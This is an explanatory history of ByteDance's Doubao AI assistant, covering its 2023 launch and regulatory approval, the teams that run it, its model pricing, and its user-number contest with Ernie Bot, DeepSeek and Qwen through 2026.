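# ByteDance's Doubao: how the chatbot was launched, who has run it, and how it became China's most-used AI assistant

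## The launch of Doubao and the creation of Flow, August 2023 to early 2024

Doubao (Chinese for "bean bun") is the AI assistant offered in China by ByteDance, which owns the short-video apps Douyin and TikTok. ByteDance opened it to outside testers on 17 August 2023 and to the public two weeks later. It has since become China's most-used AI assistant.

Zhang Yiming and Liang Rubo founded ByteDance more than a decade before it launched Doubao. Its apps have long relied on a different kind of AI, algorithms that choose what each user sees next, as Time noted in June 2023. Fortune reports that Douyin launched in 2016 and TikTok, its sister app outside China, a year later, and that TikTok has more than 1.5 billion monthly active users.

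Monthly active users (MAU) are the different people or devices that used a product at least once in a month, and daily active users (DAU) are those that used it on a single day. If 30 million people each try an app once in a 30-day month, spread evenly across the days, the app has an MAU of 30 million and an average DAU of one million. If the same people come back every day, both figures are 30 million. MAU measures reach, while DAU is closer to a measure of habit, so comparing one chatbot's MAU with another's DAU makes no sense.

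A chatbot is a product built on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. The product is everything around the model, including the app and website, the sign-up, the ready-made characters and the buttons for rating answers. A company can replace the model without changing the app, and it can sell the same model to other businesses for use in their own products. ByteDance eventually divided this work among separate units.

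### ByteDance's position in mid-2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but did not officially offer it in China, which left the market to local firms. Baidu, the country's leading search company, began invitation-only tests of Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023, according to KrASIA's *Baidu's Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*, a translation of a report by the Chinese tech outlet 36Kr. Alibaba introduced its model Tongyi Qianwen in April, when ByteDance still had no public chatbot in China.

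ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, later blamed the staff for the delay, complaining in a speech that employees had started talking about ChatGPT only in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). This account comes from ByteDance, which posted excerpts of the speech on its WeChat account. The company had set up an AI laboratory in 2016, according to the Chinese electronics-industry newspaper 中国电子报 (2023), but it lacked a large group working on language models. *China's ByteDance Sets Up New Division Focusing on AI Applications* (Liao and Zhu, 2023) reported that recruitment for its new AI teams began in February 2023 and that the language-model team, under the search division, had around ten people. That headcount probably dates from the first months of the effort.

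The first sign of a chatbot came on 9 June 2023, when TechNode (2023) relayed a report by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet that ByteDance was testing one internally under the codename "Grace". ByteDance confirmed the test, and a representative told the South China Morning Post that the project was "still in its infancy" (Feng, *TikTok owner ByteDance is testing ChatGPT-like chatbot*). An anonymous tester told Feng that ByteDance had built Grace inside Feishu, its workplace messaging and collaboration platform (Lark outside China), and had given access only to a select group of employees. Another anonymous tester described a pop-up message stating that the chatbot ran on several language models, according to Time. ByteDance was also testing a search helper named Tako inside TikTok with some users in the Philippines.

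Two months later, on 7 August, TMTPost's *ByteDance Said to Launch ChatGPT-Like Grace Public Beta, Jumping into AIGC Market* relayed another Tech Planet report, about a test website where Grace answered questions and drew pictures on request. The person in charge of the project told Tech Planet that Grace was "not a mature product yet" and remained far behind the leading chatbots overseas. Jiang reported in *TikTok owner ByteDance ratchets up internal test of AI chatbot 'Grace'* that some employees were lukewarm about it. A ByteDance representative told Jiang that Grace would be available only in China. TMTPost reported that people with an invitation or an authorised account could log in, even with a Gmail address, but Jiang wrote that the site accepted only ByteDance's corporate email accounts.

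### The test of 17 August

Ten days after that admission of immaturity, the company announced that outside testing of Doubao had begun. Pandaily's *ByteDance Launches Its First Large-scale AI Conversation Product "Dou Bao"* identified Doubao as the renamed Grace project.

Users signed up with a phone number, a Douyin account or an Apple ID. Doubao ran on the web and on Android phones, while iPhone owners had to install it through TestFlight, Apple's service for testing apps before release. TechNode, which took these details from the Chinese site IT Home, called the release "invitation testing", but Pandaily wrote that anyone who downloaded the app could register without an invitation code. The two reports may describe different days of the test.

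Doubao's first functions were chat, help with writing and English practice. Its opening page offered several ready-made characters: Doubao itself, an English teacher named Elaine, a writing assistant and a talkative companion named Xiao Ning. The app could read its answers aloud. Users could rate an answer with a thumbs up or down, or ask for another one, which gave ByteDance material for improving the replies. They could also make a custom chatbot by opening a new conversation, naming its character and steering it through their questions. Pandaily gave the example of a companion for talking about music, and compared the feature to the AI companion apps popular at the time.

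Doubao ran on Yunque, a model ByteDance had developed itself. Yunque means "skylark", and the model's English name is Skylark. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) still used the English name. According to 中国电子报, ByteDance never formally announced the model, and its name surfaced only when the first list of approved models came out at the end of August. Caixin Global (2024) noted that the model was later named Doubao as well.

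### Approval and public opening

New regulations are a likely reason ByteDance showed outsiders a chatbot that its own staff called immature. On 10 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August, two days before the Doubao test. According to Reuters' *China's Baidu, others make ChatGPT-like bots publicly available* (2023), companies had until then been able to run only small public tests, and with the new rules in place they widened the tests, switched on more features and did more marketing. ByteDance's timing fits that pattern, though none of its recorded statements gives the rules as the reason.

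The measures (Cyberspace Administration of China, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. They also restrict what a chatbot may write. Doubao had to comply with Article 17, which requires a provider whose service can influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms with the authorities, as the lawyers 解 and 赵 (2023) explained in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. In practice this requirement worked as a licence, because a company had to wait for clearance before a full public launch. Yicai Global reported that by the end of August Chinese developers had launched almost 80 language models with more than a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but without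 approval they could test them only on small groups of users.

App stores were already enforcing earlier rules. According to 解 and 赵, a leading app-store operator announced on 31 July that it was removing nearly 100 apps with ChatGPT-related services because they lacked permits to operate in China. Approved local chatbots therefore faced little lawful competition from abroad.

News of the first approvals came late on 30 August, and the chatbots opened within hours. Pandaily's *China Approves the First Batch of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* listed eight developers, five in Beijing (Baidu, ByteDance, Zhipu AI, Baichuan and the Chinese Academy of Sciences) and three in Shanghai (SenseTime, MiniMax and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory). It listed ByteDance's model as Yunque and did not mention Doubao by name. Doubao opened to the public on 31 August, according to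 a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *ByteDance and Baidu Release AI Chatbots to Public After Regulatory Approval*.

Baidu and SenseTime confirmed their launches in statements. ByteDance opened its chatbot but did not answer Bloomberg's questions for *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) or immediately respond to Reuters.

Other outlets counted eleven approvals instead of eight, including Jiemian News in *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* and Global Times in *China approves first batch of AI language models* (2023), which qualified the figure with "reportedly". The clearest explanation, in Li's (2023) *iFlytek Releases Large AI Model to Public following Baidu and Douyin*, is that eleven developers obtained approval in late August and eight of their models became available on 31 August. The other three developers were probably iFlytek,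 Tencent and Huawei. iFlytek, a speech-technology company, told China Daily (2023) that it was in the first batch, and it opened its chatbot to the public in early September. DigiTimes' *China greenlights first batch of 11 LLMs* named Tencent and Huawei. All three have their headquarters outside Beijing and Shanghai, which would explain why a list by city left them out. This account is pieced together from separate reports, however. Even the eight models were not all in use on 31 August, since a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had not yet introduced its service.

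The approval process let ByteDance, which had started late, draw level with Baidu in public access and move ahead of Alibaba. Ernie Bot had been in testing for five months longer than Doubao, but Baidu could not open it to everyone until the day ByteDance opened Doubao. Alibaba was still waiting to launch its own chatbot. Baidu kept the advantage of a known name, and Reuters reported that Ernie Bot went to the top of the free apps in Apple's Chinese store on 31 August.

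### Flow, Seed and Volcano Engine

The unit that runs Doubao became public three months later, on 27 November 2023, when 36Kr reported that ByteDance had recently set up an AI department named Flow. According to ChainCatcher's account of that report, *ByteDance has established a new AI department called Flow* (2023), "multiple independent sources" told 36Kr about the department and its technical head, Hong Dingkun, a ByteDance vice president of technology. A single "knowledgeable source" named the business head as Zhu Wenjia, who already led the company's language-model team. In a recruitment post, Flow described itself as an AI innovation team with two products already on the market, Doubao in China and Cici (which ByteDance later renamed) overseas, and several more in preparation.

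The post is the closest thing to a statement from ByteDance. 中国电子报 asked the company to confirm that Flow existed but had received no answer when it went to press on 8 December. Reports of the two appointments therefore relied on unnamed sources, although later reporting on ByteDance's AI organisation is consistent with those reports.

Sources told Liao and Zhu that key people had moved to Flow from Lark and Douyin to create a new consumer product. The transfers from Lark are consistent with the tester's claim in June that ByteDance had built Grace inside that platform. Doubao had also been open for three months when the new department became known, and together with the transfers this suggests that Flow took over a chatbot that other teams had started. On the day the Flow story broke, ByteDance also confirmed its retreat from video games. Its gaming arm, Nuverse, told Yicai that it would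 try to spin off the games it had released and shut down most of the unreleased ones.

Flow was responsible for consumer products. The models behind Doubao and other products came from Seed, a research team set up in 2023, according to its own introduction (ByteDance Seed, 2025). Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* dates the creation of both Seed and Flow to the end of 2023. If so, Yunque is older than Seed in its present form and presumably came from the language-model team under Zhu Wenjia. Zhu also ran Flow's business side and, according to TMTPost, product research and development at TikTok. ByteDance therefore began with separate organisations for models and products but the same executive over both.

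Volcano Engine, the company's cloud business, handled sales to other companies and was operating before either of the new units appeared. In late June 2023, while ByteDance was preparing its own chatbot, Volcano Engine launched Volcano Ark, a platform where business customers could try several language models and choose among them. The models then all came from outside suppliers. TMTPost counted seven, including Baichuan, MiniMax and a group at Fudan University, and judged that ByteDance was still at an early stage with models of its own. Volcano Engine could sell access in June, two months before the first approvals, because products for businesses did not need prior clearance.

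By early 2024, Flow's Bot Studio team had produced a third product, Coze, a platform for building AI applications. The Doubao and Cici product teams had grown to around 50 people, about ten of them on Cici, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Gathers Multiple Executives to Increase AI R&D*. That figure excludes the researchers who built the models. Qi Junyuan, a vice president of products at Feishu, transferred to Flow. TMTPost's *ByteDance Suggests Chinese Sora Rival Boximator is Too Premature to Use* cited an unnamed person close to ByteDance as saying that Zhu Jun, a former TikTok product manager who had become ByteDance's vice president of product and strategy, had taken charge of Flow's products.

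## Passing Ernie Bot and answering DeepSeek, 2024 to August 2025

Pandaily, citing unnamed sources, reported that Doubao had 2 million monthly active users in December 2023 and twice as many in January 2024. By August 2025 it had 157 million, more than any other AI app in China. During that time, Doubao overtook Baidu's Ernie Bot and then spent roughly half a year behind DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose chatbot attracted a huge audience in early 2025.

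### Alex Zhu and Flow's products

Before he worked on a chatbot, Zhu Jun, known outside China as Alex Zhu, co-founded the short-video app Musical.ly and later headed TikTok. In May 2020 he became ByteDance's vice-president of product and strategy, making way at TikTok for a Disney executive, Kevin Mayer, according to Qu's *After a short-lived stint as TikTok chief*.

Accounts differ on when he took over Flow's products. TMTPost's *Bytedance Shifts Focus to AI as Feishu CEO Resigns* does not list him among the unit's first leaders, but by February 2024 he was in charge of its products. The reports on Flow's founding mention no earlier head of products, so the post was probably new.

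TAIBO's *ByteFlow team adjustment* (2025) gave a much earlier date, saying he became responsible for Flow in March 2023, when ByteDance decided to explore AI products. That was eight months before the unit became known. He may have worked on AI products from that spring without yet holding the post. By September 2025 TAIBO described him as the manager of all of Flow, so his role had apparently grown, but it is unclear when.

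Alex Zhu told a ByteDance conference in Beijing on 15 May 2024 that Doubao users had created more than 8 million custom chatbots in the app, China Internet Watch reported. According to the same report, ByteDance was improving Doubao's speech recognition and synthetic voice to make conversations feel more human. The first version already read answers aloud and had characters with names and personalities. In *China's hottest AI bot?*, Jiang later listed this "human touch" among the reasons for the app's popularity, along with ByteDance's money and its product team.

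Caixin's *How ByteDance Pulled Ahead in China’s AI Race* (2026) described ByteDance's method as "product-first", meaning that teams design a product before the technology can fully support it and expect the models to catch up. Doubao's launch fits that description, since ByteDance opened the app to testers ten days after the head of the project called it immature.

### The price cut of May 2024

At the same conference ByteDance renamed its Yunque models Doubao, after the app, and Volcano Engine put nine of them on sale. Doubao Pro, the most capable, could take in up to 128,000 tokens at once, and Doubao Lite was the entry-level version. Others handled specialised jobs such as speech recognition, voice cloning and image generation. A year earlier Volcano Engine had been reselling other developers' models. ByteDance was late to this market too. Alibaba had opened its models to business customers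 in April 2023, and Tencent had done so that September (Dong, 2024).

The price drew the most attention. Tan Dai, the president of Volcano Engine, announced that Doubao Pro would cost as little as 0.0008 yuan per 1,000 tokens of input, the text a customer sends to the model. At that rate, one yuan (about 14 US cents) buys 1.25 million tokens, which Dong put at about 2 million Chinese characters. The price applied to the version of Doubao Pro that accepts up to 32,000 tokens, according to Jiemian News' *ByteDance launches Doubao-1.5 Pro, maintains positive gross margins despite low pricing*.

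Tan also said that Doubao was 99.8% cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-4. South China Morning Post's *TikTok owner ByteDance launches low-cost Doubao AI models for enterprises* shows that this comparison used Doubao's input price. Since that price was 0.0008 yuan per 1,000 tokens, Tan's figure implies that GPT-4 cost about 0.4 yuan, or 500 times as much.

But OpenAI had released a cheaper model, GPT-4o, that same week. China Internet Watch put its price at about 0.035 yuan per 1,000 tokens of input, 44 times Doubao's price, which made Doubao roughly 98% cheaper. GPT-4o's output, the text it writes back, cost about 0.1 yuan per 1,000 tokens, nearly three times as much as its input. Comparing only input prices therefore leaves out a large part of many customers' bills, as well as the quality of the answers.

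Tan also compared Doubao's price with those of similar Chinese models. Lv (2024), in *ByteDance's Volcano Engine Starts Price War in China's Enterprise LLMs Sector*, reported Tan's own figure for their average price, 0.12 yuan per 1,000 tokens, which made Doubao 99.3% cheaper.

He attributed the low price partly to the models' design and partly to how ByteDance ran them, spreading the work of answering requests over many machines and scheduling different kinds of computing jobs together. The models handled 120 billion tokens and 30 million images a day and were built into more than 50 of ByteDance's own businesses. Tan told the conference that heavy use improves a model and "dramatically reduces the unit cost" of running it. He argued that businesses were unsure what AI could do for them and needed cheaper ways to experiment.

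Tan denied that ByteDance was starting a price war, but its competitors cut their prices within a week. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) reports that Alibaba reduced some prices by up to 97% on 21 May, and that hours later Baidu made two lighter models, Ernie Speed and Ernie Light, free for business users. iFlytek followed on 22 May, charging 0.21 yuan per 10,000 input tokens, still about 26 times ByteDance's rate.

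ByteDance may not have been selling at a loss. Sources told Jiemian News in January 2025 that the Doubao models had kept a positive gross margin since the price cut, and that the margin on the new Doubao-1.5 Pro was 50%. Gross margin normally leaves out research costs, however, so the models may still have lost money overall.

The price cut applied to businesses that bought access to the models. The Doubao app was free before and after, so the cut cannot directly explain why the app gained users.

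### Overtaking Ernie Bot

Doubao passed Ernie Bot in downloads in 2023 and in monthly users by the spring of 2024, at least on iPhones. The evidence is data from the research firm Sensor Tower, which the Bloomberg reporter Zhang (2024) published on 20 May in *TikTok-owner ByteDance takes the lead in the race*. Doubao had almost 9 million downloads from Apple's Chinese app store in the year to April, against 8 million for Ernie Bot. It also had the most monthly active users on Apple's system, just over 4 million. Sensor Tower did not count Android phones.

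ByteDance's own figures, which Alex Zhu announced at the May conference, were far higher: more than 100 million downloads and 26 million monthly active users across phones and computers. Android and desktop use could explain much of the gap between the 26 million and Sensor Tower's 4 million, but the figures aren't detailed enough to check this. The download total also includes people who tried the app and stopped using it.

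The market was still small. The Chinese firm QuestMobile estimated that 73.8 million people used generative AI apps in March 2024, or 6% of China's mobile internet users, according to China Internet Watch. Ernie Bot's early start had given Baidu a lead among these early users, but most potential customers had not yet chosen a chatbot.

Baidu was also the only company among the top five to charge for a better version of its chatbot. Ernie Bot 4.0 cost 59.90 yuan a month, according to Lim. Sensor Tower estimated that Ernie Bot had earned less than $500,000 from subscriptions and in-app purchases since March 2023. Charging may have driven some users to free competitors, although no source measures that.

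By November 2024, Doubao had 51 million monthly active users, according to a count that Jiang reported from Aicpb.com, a website that tracks AI products. Baidu's app, by then renamed Wenxiaoyan, had 12.5 million, and Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot AI, had 10 million. ByteDance had still not announced a plan to make money from Doubao.

### DeepSeek's lead

DeepSeek took first place within weeks of releasing its R1 model in January 2025. QuestMobile counted 190 million monthly active users for DeepSeek's app and 110 million for Doubao in the first quarter, according to AI Proem's *ByteDance’s AI Legacy and Strategy*. Doubao's audience had apparently kept growing, since 110 million is about double Aicpb's count from the previous autumn. Even allowing for the change of source, a large fall is unlikely. DeepSeek seems to have attracted many people who were new to chatbots, rather than drawing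 its users mainly from Doubao.

In April, Doubao passed DeepSeek on the Apple App Store's list of top free apps, ranking second behind Hongguo, ByteDance's short-drama app. The list reflects new downloads, and DeepSeek still had more users.

DeepSeek led Doubao in monthly users until about July 2025. Chow, in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app*, reported QuestMobile's figures for August: 157 million monthly active users for Doubao, up 6.6% from July, and 143 million for DeepSeek, down 4%. Chow wrote that Doubao "remains" the most popular app, but those percentages imply that DeepSeek was slightly ahead in July, with about 149 million users to Doubao's 147 million. Rounding could account for most of that gap.

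QuestMobile also estimated that almost 40% of the people who stopped using DeepSeek's chatbot in May switched to Doubao.

Between the first quarter and August, DeepSeek's monthly audience fell by 47 million and Doubao's rose by the same number. If 40% of DeepSeek's net loss had gone to Doubao, about 19 million of Doubao's new users would have come from DeepSeek and 28 million from elsewhere. This estimate is rough, because the 40% share is from May and may not hold for other months. The true number of switchers could also be higher, since new users offset some of DeepSeek's departures.

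### ByteDance's response

Many of China's large internet companies responded to DeepSeek by adding its model to their own apps. AI Proem listed Tencent's WeChat, Baidu, Meituan and Xiaohongshu among them. ByteDance kept Doubao on its own models and added features.

ByteDance introduced a new voice model in the Doubao app on 20 January 2025. ByteDance's *Doubao Realtime Voice Model Is Available Upon Release! High EQ and IQ* (2025) contrasts it with the usual chain of separate systems, which turn the user's words into text, write a reply and then read it aloud. The new model handled listening and speaking together, which shortened the delay and let users interrupt. In May ByteDance added live video calls, which let users point a phone's camera at something and talk to Doubao about it.

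ByteDance again competed on price for business customers. In June 2025 it released Doubao 1.6 at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens, the same as in May 2024, and 8 yuan per million output tokens. AI Proem calculated that this was about 63% cheaper than DeepSeek's R1 for requests of up to 32,000 tokens. By then the Doubao models were processing more than 16 trillion tokens a day, roughly 137 times the volume of a year earlier, but that total includes work for other companies and does not measure use of the app.

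ByteDance was also hiring senior researchers. Zhou Chang, the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen model team, joined in August 2024. Wu Yonghui arrived from Google in February 2025 to lead basic research at Seed. According to Caixin, Wu had spent 17 years at Google, became a vice-president of research at its AI laboratory DeepMind in 2023, and contributed to the Gemini model. Caixin linked ByteDance's recruiting success to its heavy spending on computing power, which researchers need for experiments.

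Wu's arrival probably had a limited effect on Doubao's competition with DeepSeek. Doubao was already growing quickly when he joined, and Caixin dated his first major breakthrough at ByteDance to February 2026, when the company launched the video model Seedance 2.0.

### Competing explanations

Analysts most often credit Douyin for Doubao's growth. Counterpoint Research's *How ByteDance Cracked the Code for Consumer AI in China* argues that in consumer AI the best distribution beats the best technology. According to AI Proem, ByteDance built Doubao's AI features into Douyin and promoted the chatbot as a contact in users' message lists, alongside their friends. Caixin reported that Douyin's traffic brought in users more cheaply and in larger numbers than rivals could manage.

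Douyin cannot be the whole explanation, though. It was already one of China's largest apps in 2023, when Doubao had only 2 million monthly users. Tencent had an even better channel in WeChat, with more than a billion users, yet its chatbot Yuanbao stayed behind Doubao. DeepSeek reached 190 million people without a social or video app of its own. Promotion inside Douyin probably did more to keep Doubao in front of people month after month, and DeepSeek had no comparable way to do that.

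Advertising is a weaker explanation for 2025. Caixin reported that Doubao spent less on advertising that year than Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Ant Afu and Qwen, the three biggest spenders among Chinese AI apps. In KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*, a ByteDance insider said that Doubao had cost less to market than any other ByteDance product to reach 100 million daily users, though the insider had an obvious interest in saying so. Such totals may also omit the space ByteDance gives Doubao inside Douyin, which another company would have to pay for.

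Neither claim covers 2024, when Doubao overtook Ernie Bot. AI Proem called ByteDance's efforts to win users before DeepSeek's rise "aggressive", so advertising may well have mattered more in that contest.

Voice and image functions fit the timing of the recovery better. ByteDance introduced video calls in May 2025, the month QuestMobile found many of DeepSeek's former users moving to Doubao. Chow linked Doubao's lead to regular upgrades of this kind. Li Bangzhu, the founder of Aicpb.com, told Chow that the team constantly asked which practical problems it needed to solve, "rather than merely piling up model capabilities". Caixin also credited video, voice and support for Chinese dialects with keeping people in the app.

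The timing in May suggests a connection, but QuestMobile's estimate covers only where people went, not why. Some users liked Doubao for more basic reasons. A consultant in Hangzhou told Jiang in 2024 that it was good for editing text, and a software salesman in Beijing liked how easy it was to use.

DeepSeek's problems may also have helped Doubao. Overloaded servers could have driven people away during the first rush, but they are a less likely explanation for the losses that continued into August, when the app had far fewer users. Some people may also have left DeepSeek's chatbot because they could use the same model in other apps, such as WeChat. That would help explain DeepSeek's decline, but not the move to Doubao, which ran on ByteDance's own models.

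## Zhao Qi, competition from Qwen and the move into office work, September 2025 to December 2026

About a month after Doubao regained first place from DeepSeek, ByteDance put Zhao Qi in charge of it. He took over on 24 September 2025, according to TAIBO, which cited unnamed sources. He had headed human resources for ByteDance's AI teams, and before that worked on user growth and advertising at Douyin. He reported to Alex Zhu, and the managers of Doubao's phone app, computer version and model strategy now reported to him.

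TAIBO added that Tong Yao, a product manager at Feishu, would also report to Zhao Qi, so that Doubao and Feishu's office software could work more closely together. Ten months later, in July 2026, ByteDance split up the Feishu team, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Consolidates AI Office Tools Around Doubao* (2026). The product staff joined Doubao, under Zhao Qi, and the people who sold Feishu to companies joined Volcano Engine.

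### User numbers

Doubao's monthly users more than doubled in Zhao Qi's first year. Parameter's *China AI apps user decline* put the number at 172 million in September 2025, using QuestMobile's data, and Caixin reported 227 million for December. Growth was fastest in early 2026. 每日新闻摘录's *豆包月活3.45亿一家独大！稳居AI应用榜首* (2026) reported QuestMobile's March count of 345 million, more than DeepSeek and Alibaba's chatbot Qwen combined.

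Caixin dates QuestMobile's next widely quoted figure, 382 million users, to June, while TechNode dates it to May. TMTPost gave 368 million for May, and TechNode also reported that Doubao gained 13.78 million users in June. Together these make about 382 million, so the figure is for June.

观点网's *QuestMobile报告称AI应用入口大战接近尾声 豆包DeepSeek月人均使用超65次* (2026) reported 419 million Doubao users for September 2026. QuestMobile described this as a total without duplicates and published it in a comparison of ByteDance's own apps, so it may not be exactly comparable with the earlier figures. The difference is probably small, because Douyin has 1.029 billion users both in that comparison and in QuestMobile's half-year ranking, which appeared in 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026).

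Another data firm, Xsignal, has a much higher count of 528 million for June (杜 and 罗, 2026, *AI App半年考*). Xsignal includes use of Doubao's website as well as the app, which probably explains most of the gap of 146 million. Its figures for Qwen and DeepSeek are also higher than QuestMobile's, and Doubao leads by a wide margin in both sets.

Daily figures are scarcer. Caixin reported that Doubao's daily active users across several platforms had peaked above 100 million by December 2025. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026) cited a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that the number had passed 200 million by September.

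| Month | Source | What it counts | Doubao | Qwen | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | QuestMobile, via Parameter | MAU, app | 172 million | – | – |
| December 2025 | QuestMobile, via Caixin | MAU, app | 227 million | – | – |
| December 2025 | Caixin | DAU, peak, several platforms | over 100 million | – | – |
| March 2026 | QuestMobile, via 每日新闻摘录 | MAU, app | 345 million | 166 million | 127 million |
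| May 2026 | QuestMobile, via TMTPost | MAU, app | 368 million | – | – |
| June 2026 | QuestMobile, via Caixin | MAU, app | 382 million | 167 million | 130 million |
| June 2026 | Xsignal, via 杜 and 罗 | MAU, app and website | 528 million | over 200 million | 165 million |
| September 2026 | QuestMobile, via 观点网 | MAU, without duplicates | 419 million | – | – |
| September 2026 | LatePost, via TechNode | DAU | over 200 million | – | – |

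### The Lunar New Year contest of 2026

The jump between December and March coincided with the most expensive promotion of Chinese AI apps up to that time. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent 4.5 billion yuan (about $650 million) on cash subsidies for their apps around the Lunar New Year, according to Caixin. ByteDance spent 1 billion yuan to become the exclusive AI cloud partner of the Spring Festival Gala, the variety show that state television broadcasts on Lunar New Year's Eve. During the broadcast on 16 February, ByteDance gave away more than 10,000 gadgets that ran on the Doubao models.

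Qwen gained the most attention from the contest. According to Xsignal figures published by Du and Luo, its monthly users rose from 72 million in January to 322 million in February. The number fell to between 170 million and 190 million when the gifts stopped, then climbed back above 200 million in June. This was still nearly three times the January figure, so Alibaba kept a good part of the growth it had paid for.

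Tencent kept fewer of the users it gained from its campaign. It offered 1 billion yuan in cash gifts through Yuanbao and relied on WeChat users to share them. When the campaign ended, Tencent announced that Yuanbao had 114 million monthly users and more than 50 million daily users. By June, Xsignal counted only 79 million monthly users, almost 40% below the February peak.

Qwen probably did not pass Doubao in monthly users, even in February. Xsignal's June figure for Doubao was nearly 60% above January's, which puts January at a little over 330 million, close to Qwen's 322 million. But Doubao had reached about 500 million by March, and Qwen could have led in February only if Doubao had lost users during its own campaign. Doubao also stayed first that month in the media attention ranking that 杜 and 罗's newspaper compiles with Xsignal. Neither measure covers downloads or users on a single day,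 and cash gifts could have briefly put Qwen ahead on those.

Qwen took the lead in media attention in April and held it through June, ending Doubao's nine months in first place. Doubao dropped to third in May and June, but its audience reached a record 528 million in June.

The Gala may have brought in many of Doubao's new users, but nobody has separated its effect from Douyin's promotion or from growth already under way. By Xsignal's count, Doubao added roughly 170 million monthly users between January and March and did not lose them in the spring.

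### Computing costs and paid tiers

Each use of a chatbot costs its owner money. The Doubao models' daily volume rose from 120 billion tokens in May 2024 to more than 30 trillion by the end of September 2025, according to datayuan's report from a Volcano Engine event, *火山引擎发布豆包系列模型升级,披露日均tokens超30万亿* (2025). It reached 120 trillion in March 2026, a thousand times the May 2024 volume, and 180 trillion in June.

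Chatbot users account for only part of this total, which also covers business customers and ByteDance's other products. From September 2025 to June 2026 the token count grew about sixfold, while Doubao's monthly audience grew 2.2 times on QuestMobile's figures. Much of the growth probably came from outside the app, though it is also possible that each person was using far more tokens. KrASIA's *Volcano Engine bets better models not lower prices will decide the MaaS* points to coding and video, which had given businesses new uses for the models since the second half of 2025.

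ByteDance budgeted almost 160 billion yuan (about $23 billion) for AI in 2026, according to Caixin. More than half was for chips, 20 billion yuan for improving its language models and their applications, and 5 billion for research and for hiring specialists. In June a TMTPost headline said ByteDance's computing capacity was under pressure and asked who would pay for the hundreds of millions of people using China's AI apps.

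In May 2026 ByteDance announced paid tiers for Doubao, which had been free since its launch. The South China Morning Post reported on 3 June that the app had lost 6 million users.

If the loss of 6 million in May was of monthly users, Doubao more than recovered it in June, when it gained 13.78 million. QuestMobile counted 345 million monthly users in March and 368 million in May, so a fall of 6 million during May would put April at about 374 million, which is plausible. The timing of the loss does not prove that the prices drove people away.

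Other developers were also running short of computing power. In July Moonshot AI cut back some of Kimi's consumer services to protect capacity for paying users, 杜 and 罗 reported.

### Where the lead is narrower

Doubao has far more users than DeepSeek, but its average user no longer spends more time in the app than DeepSeek's does. QuestMobile estimated that the average DeepSeek user spent 136.7 minutes in the app in September 2026, compared with 132.5 minutes for Doubao. Doubao's users opened their app slightly more often that month, 72.0 times compared with 65.9 for DeepSeek's, according to 观点网.

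The trend matters more than the four-minute gap. Since June, time per person had fallen by 7.8% at Doubao and risen by 9.5% at DeepSeek. These changes imply June averages of about 144 minutes for Doubao and 125 for DeepSeek, so Doubao lost a 19-minute lead in a single quarter. Uses per person also fell by 6.1% at Doubao and rose by 5.8% at DeepSeek.

Average time per user may have fallen because Doubao added people who used it less than its existing users did, rather than because regular users were losing interest. Multiplying average time by the number of users gives about 55 billion minutes in both June and September, assuming QuestMobile's user counts for the two months are comparable.

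Qwen is much further behind on this measure. 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, gives fewer than 20 uses per person a month for Qwen and 38.7 for Yuanbao. 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026) also puts Doubao and DeepSeek far ahead of both. Alibaba's cash gifts and later promotion won Qwen a large audience, but its users don't yet use it as often as Doubao's users use Doubao.

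Alibaba looks stronger when Quark, its app for search, study and handling files, is counted alongside Qwen. Xsignal put Quark's monthly audience in June at around 200 million, about the same as Qwen's. Together they had roughly 400 million users to Doubao's 528 million, although many people presumably use both Quark and Qwen.

All these rankings also cover only stand-alone AI apps. QuestMobile counted 499 million users of such apps in its half-year report, but 观点网's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57亿 同比增长44%* (2026) gives 1.157 billion users of general AI assistants in September, about 90% of China's mobile internet users. The larger total probably includes assistants inside phones and other apps. Doubao ranks first among stand-alone apps, but most Chinese people encounter AI in other ways.

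### Doubao Work

ByteDance launched Doubao Work on 25 August 2026, a month after it moved Feishu's product staff to Doubao. Doubao Work is an agent that breaks a user's goal into steps, carries them out and delivers the result. ByteDance told Caixin that combining its office tools would help it coordinate products and engineering, and that existing users would keep their rights and services.

Its competitors had reorganised a few weeks earlier. Tencent moved another agent business into the department behind its work agent, WorkBuddy, on 20 July, and Alibaba combined three products into Qwen Office on 3 August, according to 杜, 罗 and 任 (2026) in *AI应用月报*. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI* described the launch as part of a general shift to office software, after the companies had spent billions of yuan to win consumers.

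On 18 November ByteDance said Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users and over 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) in annual recurring revenue from businesses, which is the amount its current contracts would bring in over a year. Tencent said the same day that WorkBuddy had more than 10 million daily users and annualised revenue above $500 million, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*.

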